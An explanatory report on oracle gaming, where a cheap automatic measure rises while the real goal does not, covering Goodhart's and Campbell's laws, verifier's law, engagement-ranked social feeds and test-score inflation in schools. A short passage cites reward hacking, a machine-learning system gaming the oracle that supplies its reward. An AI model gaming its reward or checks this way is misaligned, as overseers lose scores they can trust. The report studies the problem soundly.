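# Oracle gaming: when a cheap automatic measure is optimised at the expense of the real goal

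## Cheap checks, proxies and the idea that what can be checked can be automated

Oracle gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. An oracle here is any procedure that judges whether an output is good, such as a test suite for software, a school exam, a count of clicks, a human rating or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Many oracles now run automatically and cost almost nothing to use, so a company, a school system or a machine-learning system can try many things and keep whatever scores well. This often works, but sometimes the score rises while what people wanted stays the same or gets worse. Few people use the phrase "oracle gaming"; economists know the phenomenon as Goodhart's law, social scientists as Campbell's law and machine-learning researchers as reward hacking, and some writers call it proxy failure.

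The managers of a call centre want callers' problems solved. This is the target, meaning what the people who set up a measure want. A dashboard can't show whether a problem was solved, so the managers look at call length, on the theory that good agents are quick. Call length is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The oracle is a rule in the phone system that marks every call under six minutes as a success. Its availability is high because it is instant and free and runs on every call. Its quality, which is separate from availability, is how well its verdicts track the target, including after people start adjusting their work to satisfy the rule.

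In the first month the rule may work fairly well, since quick calls are probably a bit better on average. Then the company ties bonuses to it, which gives agents a reason to look for ways to keep calls short. This increases the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a person or process searches for outputs that score well. Some agents learn the billing system better. Others transfer difficult callers just before the six minutes are up, which ends the call and counts as a success. Such a transfer is a false positive, a bad output that the oracle accepts. A patient twenty-minute call that untangles a billing error is a false negative, a good output that the oracle rejects. The agents who transfer callers are gaming the oracle, even if they sincerely think the other department can help, because gaming in this sense needs no intent. To find out how bad things are, the managers could ring a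 random sample of callers a week later and ask whether the problem has gone away, without tying anyone's pay to the answers. This would be a held-out measure, a second measure of the same target that nobody is rewarded for meeting.

The word "oracle" comes from software testing. Someone who runs a program to test it needs a way to tell whether the output is right, and testers call that a test oracle. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-testable Programs* is an early treatment of programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the right answer is too hard in practice. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the perfect oracle a myth, and recalls that Greek tragedy is full of people who misread an oracle and came to grief. A tester who relies on one can miss a fault that the oracle passed, or raise a false alarm over a program that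 behaved properly. These are the false positive and the false negative again. (Two other current meanings do not apply here: in AI safety an "oracle" is often a system that only answers questions, and on blockchains it is a feed that supplies outside data to automated contracts.)

### The optimistic thesis

Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) calls this asymmetry of verification and bases a general claim about AI on it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does people any good. Work done in advance can make checking easier. Once somebody has written the answer key for a maths competition, or a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem, each further check takes almost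 no effort.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, draws from this what he calls verifier's law. How easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will in time solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He spells out "verifiable" as five conditions:

- Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
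- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict correlates as tightly as possible with how good the solution is.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a plain pass or fail could not.

The list is based on how reinforcement learning works. A system makes attempts, an automatic score rates them, and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Each check provides some signal, so a system can learn more per day when checks are quick, accurate and can run in parallel. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. In this problem, the score is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it.

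Most tasks are harder to check fully, including one of Wei's own examples. He writes that engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the photos load, but can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. This is decent evidence about scores but weaker evidence about the skills that the benchmarks stand for, and Wei does not separate the two when he states his law. He writes of the history of deep learning that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized", which is also true of call length.

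Of the five conditions, speed, scale and continuous reward concern the availability of a check, while objective truth concerns whether people have settled on a target. Only low noise concerns the check's quality. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for the problem, because errors that a search can find do not average out as random errors do. Suppose a checker accepts every good output and wrongly accepts one bad output in a thousand, and a system generates 10,000 candidates, of which one is good. The checker will pass the good one and about ten bad ones. About 90% of the outputs approved by this 99.9% accurate checker are therefore bad, even before the system learns which bad outputs get through.

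Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025, in a post that MarketNews reproduced. He contrasts ordinary programs, which people write by specifying each step, with neural networks, which training finds by searching for whatever does well on an objective. *The verifiability gradient*, a note on his argument, quotes his slogan for the second kind: "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify." For Karpathy a task is verifiable if it is:

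- resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch;
- efficient, so that a system can make many attempts;
- rewardable, so that some automated process can score each attempt.

All three conditions concern availability. A task counts as rewardable if an automated process can reward attempts at it, whether or not the reward tracks what anyone wants. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, alongside mathematics and code. He seems right that AI systems will get good at such tasks, but that leaves open whether the people watching are better off.

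Karpathy has since added a different qualification to the thesis. According to an AI-generated summary of his April 2026 talk, which MarketNews also carried, capability depends both on how verifiable a task is and on how much attention the laboratories gave it in training. So even on the optimistic view, a task being easy to check is not enough, because somebody still has to train a model on it.

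### From hard oracles to none

Wei and Karpathy treat verifiability as a matter of degree without naming the degrees. A scale with names appears in *commonplace*, a public collection of working notes from 2026 on building systems with language models. The note *The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary* sorts oracles by how cheaply and reliably they can tell whether an output is correct. (The "bitter lesson" is Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise.)

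| Kind of oracle | What it provides | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | An exact, cheap check that gives the same verdict every time | Unit tests, type checks, cryptographic verification |
| Soft | A score that correlates with the real thing | BLEU (a measure of a translation's overlap with a human one), helpfulness rubrics |
| Interactive | Feedback from a person on request | User edits, thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers |
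| Delayed | A verdict that arrives later | Whether the customer left, whether the bug surfaced |
| None | Impressions and anecdotes | |

The note's practical advice is to move tasks up this scale. Logging users' corrections gives a task that had no oracle an interactive one. Regression tests, which re-check known failures after every change, turn a delayed oracle into a hard one for those failures. According to the note, adding a format check also turns the soft question "does this look right?" into the hard question "does this parse?" But the check gives an exact answer to a different and less important question, and a system under pressure to pass it could produce perfectly formatted nonsense.

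Unit tests, at the top of the scale, have the same problem. They give exact results for the cases somebody wrote down, but the goal is usually software that also works in all the others. "Hard" therefore describes how definite a result is, not how closely it tracks the goal. The note's caveats partly cover this: a proxy score that seems reliable may turn out to correlate poorly with the real objective, and people may not discover it until they test at scale.

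A companion note, *The boundary of automation is the boundary of verification*, makes the strongest version of this claim. It argues that tasks become automatable when verification takes little effort and resist automation when it takes a lot, however capable the model. If so, the way to automate more is to build better oracles before better models. The note draws on the scale above, an argument about which skills the labour market pays for, and the pattern of confidence in an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but describes these as not fully independent. It is labelled "seedling" and includes the counterexample that people happily automate low-stakes translation with poor checking, because mistakes do little harm.

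The phrase "oracle gaming", as this report uses it, comes from the same list of caveats. One entry, "Oracle gaming is unaddressed", criticises the framework for treating an oracle's availability as uniformly good. Its three examples are recommendation algorithms that optimise engagement, teaching to the test, and reward hacking, in which a machine-learning system games the oracle that supplies its reward. In such cases, according to the entry, "the oracle exists and is cheap, yet automation against it is actively harmful." That is a large exception to leave in a list of caveats, because engagement-ranked feeds alone are among the largest automated systems ever built.

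### Goodhart's joke and Campbell's laws

Economists ran into this problem with the money supply in the early 1970s. According to Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, the Bank of England asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested that it was, for both broad and narrow definitions of money. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". His equation for money demand broke down within a couple of years, as broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain.

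Similar equations were failing in most developed countries. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst failure almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's preferred measure, stayed stable. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he generalised this into a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

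The British episode may not have been gaming in any ordinary sense. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to banks that were newly free to compete and bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again. This increases the money supply without anybody buying or making anything. His critics blamed lax policy. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example in which nobody misbehaves. Sales of wedding rings predict weddings and, loosely, births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably destroy it, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

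Most people now quote the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number that people have to hit, which this report calls the proxy.) Her version is more absolute than Goodhart's "will tend to", and his evidence does not support a claim that strong. It also leaves out the point in Goodhart's entry that authorities want to be seen to meet the targets they set, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. This means that the people who run an oracle can have a stake in its false positives.

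Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a darker version at about the same time. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track.

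He counted these as two laws, and one of his examples, the share of crimes that a police force solves, illustrates both. Officers under pressure to raise this "clearance rate" could make the number inaccurate by not recording complaints. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed.

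Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. He stated the laws "at least for the U.S. scene" but thought the problem might be universal. He pointed to Soviet nail factories that would make only the largest nails if planners set the goal by weight, and only the smallest if they set it by number. His best comparison resembles Goodhart's between two kinds of money. In Chicago, he observed, people distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate safeguards, but widely trusted the census, which had few. Votes decided jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so nobody had much reason to corrupt it.

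Wei and Campbell agree that a measure will move if people try hard enough to move it, but they disagree about what happens to the real goal. The hexagons do get smaller, which supports Wei, and the burglar does confess to other people's crimes, which supports Campbell. The open question is when an easy-to-run oracle helps and when it harms.

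## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed is the list of posts people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until July 2023). Most large platforms order it by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a particular user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Each action serves as an oracle, letting the platform score a post within seconds, at almost no cost, on every visit by every user.

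It is hard to judge how good a measure engagement is, because people want different things from a feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, describe engagement ranking as a way to learn what users value from their behaviour, with the larger aim of keeping them on the platform. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so engagement may be close to its owners' real goal. Users presumably want posts they are glad to have seen. Many critics have a public goal in mind, such as less hostility between political parties. Engagement could be a good measure of one of these goals and a poor measure of another.

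### How a platform ranks posts

The documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed describes the process. When a user opens the feed, X's system:

1. gathers candidates, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before;
2. removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted;
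3. predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author or reporting the post;
4. multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting;
5. marks down authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

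The core of this is one line of arithmetic:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of a newer version of the code, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. Choosing around one post in a hundred on every visit puts a lot of optimisation pressure on whatever the score measures.

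Suppose post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is an insulting claim about a politician. The model predicts a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment for A, and a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.08 chance of a comment for B. If likes and comments have equal weight, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks higher. If a comment is worth 15 likes, A scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.08 = 1.25. B then goes to the top of the feed, even if most people who see it wish they hadn't. B ranks above A whenever a comment is worth more than about 2.1 likes.

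People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that the machine-learning model produces. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that most major platforms use the same kind of system as Twitter. He thought the table of weights was the most important thing Twitter released that year, and no major platform had published one before. The table wasn't in the code, because staff adjust the weights too often to keep them there.

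Twitter changed the table soon after publishing it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports the first version, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports the revised one.

| Version | Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Likes equal to one reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
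| Twitter, first 2023 table (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics) | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| Twitter, revised 2023 table (Landian News) | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| X, newer code (*A Like Is Worth 0.5*) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Post B beats post A under all three. But the weights exaggerate how much replies matter overall, because they multiply probabilities and replies are rare. If a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, the revised 2023 weights give the like 0.025 points and the reply 0.027. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that this rarity is one reason given in the code for the large weights. The large weights matter most for the unusual post that provokes far more replies than normal, and anyone who learns to write such posts can reach a large audience.

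### Changing the metric

Platforms have long known that their metrics can go wrong, and they have changed them. YouTube originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails because a click counted even if the viewer felt cheated seconds later. In 2012 it moved to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. This dealt with misleading titles and thumbnails, but hours of viewing that people later regret still count in a video's favour. YouTube later began to ask samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and to give more weight to time spent on highly rated videos.

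In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversation between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook scored these interactions by giving a like 1 point, a plain reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were adapting by posting angrier material.

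Zuckerberg's stated target was reasonable and seems to have been sincere, since he was willing to lose some viewing time for it. But a count of comments doesn't measure whether a conversation means anything to the people in it. A family argument about a news story scores at least as well as congratulations on a new baby. Facebook revised the weights several times. The angry-face reaction once counted as much as five likes, but from September 2020, according to the Washington Post, its weight was zero.

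### The defence from revealed preference

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, on the view that choices reveal preferences, while survey answers have no consequences and may only show what people think they ought to want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed would put first. A defender of engagement ranking could reply that people always describe their ideal diet as healthier than the one they eat, and that a restaurant serving only that ideal diet would soon close.

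Some evidence supports the defence. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They also mention the widespread theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached these channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for this material.

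The best-known theoretical reply is *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. It models a person with two inconsistent sets of preferences. An impulsive system, which psychologists call System 1, responds to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective one, System 2, considers whether the time is well spent. A platform can observe only the behaviour that results from both.

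In a simplified example of the problem, with invented numbers, each post takes 2 units of a reader's time. After each post, the reader impulsively continues to another with probability *p* and otherwise closes the app. The average visit then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) posts.

- On a feed of good but not very gripping posts, each post is worth 3 units and *p* is 0.5. The average visit lasts 2 posts and leaves the reader 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 units better off.
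- On a feed of gripping but mediocre posts, each post is worth 1.8 units and *p* is 0.9. The average visit lasts 10 posts and leaves the reader 10 × (2 − 1.8) = 2 units worse off.

The mediocre feed gets five times the engagement, so it would beat the good feed in any test of posts read per visit, even one run by a platform whose managers cared only about their users' welfare. This is why Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan think corporate greed doesn't fully explain the problem. In their model, more engagement sometimes does mean happier users, depending on what kind of change in the content produced it.

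In a preprint of their audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) add that a platform could use the model to find ways of detecting when its feed appeals too much to System 1. In the invented example, a reader who thought about it beforehand would stop opening the mediocre feed. Return visits over several months should therefore be a better oracle than minutes per visit, although they take longer to measure and may also reflect habit.

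The experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* gives this reply some support. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to take up the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and they were more willing to pay for a service that offered those and to use it again. The defence is right that people enjoy what they click on, but that doesn't show they would choose a feed made of it.

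### Audits of Twitter and X

The most direct way to test whether an engagement feed shows people what they want is to ask them about each post. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order. Participants rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and how it made them feel about each side.

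The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed vary. By convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with the newest tweets, the algorithm's choices:

- expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and much more when the tweets were political (0.75 SD);
- were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each);
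- left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD);
- made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and also happier (0.12 SD).

People liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but liked its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). The algorithm had selected most heavily for anger in political tweets. For Twitter as a whole, engagement was a weak oracle but not a harmful one by the users' own account, since a system that had learned from their past behaviour did barely better than showing them the newest posts.

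The audit was a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is not much like scrolling. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people find accounts to follow through the algorithm, and people who post may already write for it. Even so, comparing each person's two feeds separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of the person's own choice of accounts better than earlier studies did, many of which only showed that angry posts get more engagement.

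Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether X's feed matches the values people say they hold. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and measured their values on a standard psychological scale, which covers nineteen values, including caring, tradition and societal security. They used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared all the posts from the accounts each person followed with the subset that the "For You" algorithm promoted.

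People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between a person's values and those in the posts available from followed accounts was 0.30. The correlation between the person's values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15, which means the algorithm tended slightly to amplify values that mattered less to that person. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

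For a subset of participants, the researchers recorded likes, reposts and replies separately over the next 24 hours and compared the values expressed in those posts with the participants' own.

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

"Engagement" covers several oracles of different quality. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. If X gives replies a heavy weight, a Democrat who keeps correcting Republicans will see more Republican posts. Epstein and colleagues propose that this loop explains the gap between the parties.

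The explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are thin. The table is based on 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement consisted of replies, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers did not test the loop experimentally, though they say somebody should. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a press release about the paper, goes further and claims that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. It is also not obvious that a feed should match people's values in this sense, since someone who cares about kindness may have good reason to read about cruelty.

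Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the idea of the loop in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. X knew that angry replies brought people more such posts. According to Bier, the company had recently cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. He gave no data, so the size of the improvement is hard to assess. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller increase in the reply weight, from 5 to 20, for original posts between people who follow each other. In both accounts, X kept the oracle and limited the increase to cases where a reply is more likely to be friendly.

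In 2023, Narayanan worried about a different signal, the time people spend lingering over a post. People linger over things they would never choose to share, much as drivers slow down to look at a crash, so he was pleased that Twitter apparently didn't count it. The predictions that X listed in 2026 include lingering, but its weight seems to be small. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weight as 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of predicted lingering count as much as one certain like.

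### Do feeds change people?

Angry posts in a feed don't necessarily make the people who see them angrier. To test whether they do, researchers have to assign feeds at random and then measure attitudes, but for years they could rarely control a real platform's algorithm. Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design, lets outsiders build their own feed algorithms. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran there and published in *Nature* in 2026.

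Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the reach of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

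The engagement feed was built to maximise engagement, but it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. This suggests that in this case the score selected for outrage without increasing engagement. Brady's team may have built a weaker algorithm than Meta or X would have, and the test was limited to two months on a left-leaning network. But the team had no commercial reason to promote outrage, so the outrage was a by-product of the metric.

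The evidence on lasting attitudes is much less alarming. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on large experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first results, which were published in 2023. Some participants got a chronological feed, some saw fewer reshared posts and others saw less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes the researchers measured. In the chronological-feed study, Guess and colleagues measured polarisation between two weeks and three months after the change.

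Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran two simultaneous experiments on X, switching the algorithmic feed on for some users and off for others. Stray and colleagues report that the results for engagement and political opinions were mixed, and that affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one, did not change.

These null results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months of engagement ranking makes an ordinary user hate the other party. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Journalists and politicians would have kept writing posts for the old algorithm during the experiments, because nearly all of their readers still used it. Switching off an algorithm also does not undo its past effects on which accounts a person follows. Both objections are reasonable grounds for thinking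 an effect might exist, but they are not evidence that it does. For now, the case against engagement ranking is much stronger on what people see, and whether they want to see it, than on how it affects their politics.

### Surveys, stated values and bridging

If clicks and replies are poor oracles, platforms could use better ones. The simplest is a survey question under a post, such as "How interested are you in this?", or a "Show less" button. Many platforms already train models to predict the answers and add the predictions to the ranking score. Milli and colleagues report that eighteen experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that this can improve user retention.

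Few people answer surveys, so they provide much less data than clicks. Models have to predict nearly all the answers, and engagement still dominates the score. A survey also stops being an independent measure of the feed's quality once its predicted answers enter the score, because the system then optimises for them. The platform needs a different survey to check the result.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based entirely on stated preferences. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

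The exercise was exploratory and started from a small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. With more tweets to choose from, people might have found civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. The result is attractive, but it depends on the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, as well as on what users asked for.

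A more ambitious approach ranks whole feeds by values that people choose. Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up such feeds for themselves, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. The chosen values also became more prominent, but the study used a language model's labels both to rank posts and to measure prominence, so this result mainly shows that the re-ranking worked as designed. It does not show whether people are better off with such feeds.

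This approach also requires more of users, who have to decide what they value and how to trade one value against another. The participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* cared about the balance of views across the whole feed, which no rating of a single post can capture. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could turn into echo chambers, a prospect he called "very scary".

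Bridging tries to avoid that outcome. A bridging system promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, or that have qualities such as curiosity and compassion which should help the two sides talk. Stray and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, and they analysed 9,386 participants. About 2,700 of these kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives:

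- more posts and comments with bridging qualities;
- the same, with fewer insults and less moral outrage;
- political posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable and engaging;
- added news from 95 credible sources across the political range.

Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. On a 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the effect would reverse about two and a half years of growth. Only part of the change came from people feeling warmer toward the other party, because they also felt cooler toward their own.

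Only two of the alternatives, adding news and combining more bridging with less outrage, had a significant effect on polarisation when tested alone. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Three of the ten main outcomes they had registered in advance changed. The polarisation result is significant only at the 5% level, so it would benefit from replication, though a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop of 2.1 degrees.

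Viewing time barely changed. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking already held people's attention as well as possible, changing it should not have increased the time they spent there. Predicted clicks and replies may therefore be a flawed proxy even for the company's own interests.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. These effects are small, but they run in the opposite direction from those of the stated-preference feed, which gave people what they asked for and hid their opponents. The added news reduced polarisation but made the experience worse, so a platform that used it would have to decide whether a little less hostility justifies the annoyance. This trade-off may be avoidable. On Bluesky, people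 whose feed limited extreme posters enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed, according to Northwestern University.

None of these experiments tested the new oracles against people trying to game them. The extension changed what only a few thousand people saw, so nobody had a reason to write posts to suit its classifiers. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would post more constructively if a platform adopted bridging for everyone. Some probably would, but others would learn which phrases a classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the same attacks, just as publishers once learned what made people comment on Facebook.

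## Schools judged by test scores

People want schools to turn out adults who can read, reason and handle numbers. Nobody can observe that outcome while pupils are still children, so many governments test them regularly and judge schools by the results. American states built such systems during the 1990s. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became federal law in January 2002, required every state to test children in grades 3 to 8 and to intervene in schools that did not improve enough.

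As an oracle, an annual exam is slower and more expensive than a click, but far cheaper than following pupils into adult life. Schools are one of the best places to study oracle gaming because the same pupils, or similar ones, often take a second test that has no consequences for anyone.

### A sample that people can predict

The fifth-grade maths exam that Texas gave in 1997 had 52 questions to sample a course that covered far more than 52 facts and methods. An opinion poll similarly asks a thousand people how they will vote in order to learn about millions. A party that knew which thousand people would be polled could win them over and lead the poll without changing the election result. Teachers who can predict an exam's questions can likewise raise scores without improving students' knowledge of the rest of the course. They often can predict them, because this year's exam usually looks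 a lot like last year's.

Suppose a maths course consists of 100 equally important skills, and the exam predictably tests the same 20 every year. At first pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the others. Their mastery of the whole course is:

true mastery = 0.2 × mastery of tested skills + 0.8 × mastery of other skills

The state then starts to reward schools for their exam scores. The table shows three possible outcomes, with all figures in per cent.

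| | Tested skills | Other skills | Exam score | True mastery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rewards | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Teaching improves across the course | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Some time moves to the tested skills | 90 | 42.5 | 90 | 52 |
| More time moves to the tested skills | 90 | 35 | 90 | 46 |

In the third row, the score rises by 40 points and mastery by 2. The other 38 points are score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in what the exam is supposed to measure. In the fourth row, the pupils know less maths than before, so the rewards have done harm. This happens when mastery of the other skills falls below 40%. Nobody could distinguish these two cases by their exam scores, which are both 90. The school in the second row did the most for its pupils but has the lowest score of the three.

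The example assumes that all 100 skills matter equally. If later learning depended mostly on the 20 tested skills, such as multiplication, it might be right to move time towards them. "Teaching to the test" is a problem to the extent that the test leaves out something people care about.

An outsider could find out which row a school is in by giving its pupils a held-out exam that draws on all 100 skills. The pupils would score about 52 in the third row and 46 in the fourth. Most of what researchers know about score inflation comes from such comparisons.

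### Ways to raise a score

Teachers under pressure can teach more or teach better, for example by turning up more often, setting more homework or finding clearer explanations. This should raise scores on any reasonable exam in the subject.

Schools can also shift time towards tested content, either within a subject or by taking hours from subjects that don't count, such as history or art. Pupils learn the tested material, so their scores also rise on a second exam to the extent that it covers the same material. However, a second maths exam doesn't measure what they missed in history.

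Coaching on the exam's format teaches pupils things that are useful only in an exam, such as how to eliminate wrong options or never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. Score gains from this coaching should mostly disappear on a test with a different format.

Teachers can cheat by giving pupils the answers or by changing wrong answers on their answer sheets afterwards. The resulting score gains should disappear on any test that somebody else supervises.

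The line between cheating and exam strategy is blurry in practice. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt found many Chicago classes in which nearly every pupil's answer sheet ended with a long run of the same letter. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so teachers had either filled in the blanks themselves or told pupils to do it. The economists left this out of their estimate of cheating, partly because a teacher could defend it as good exam strategy.

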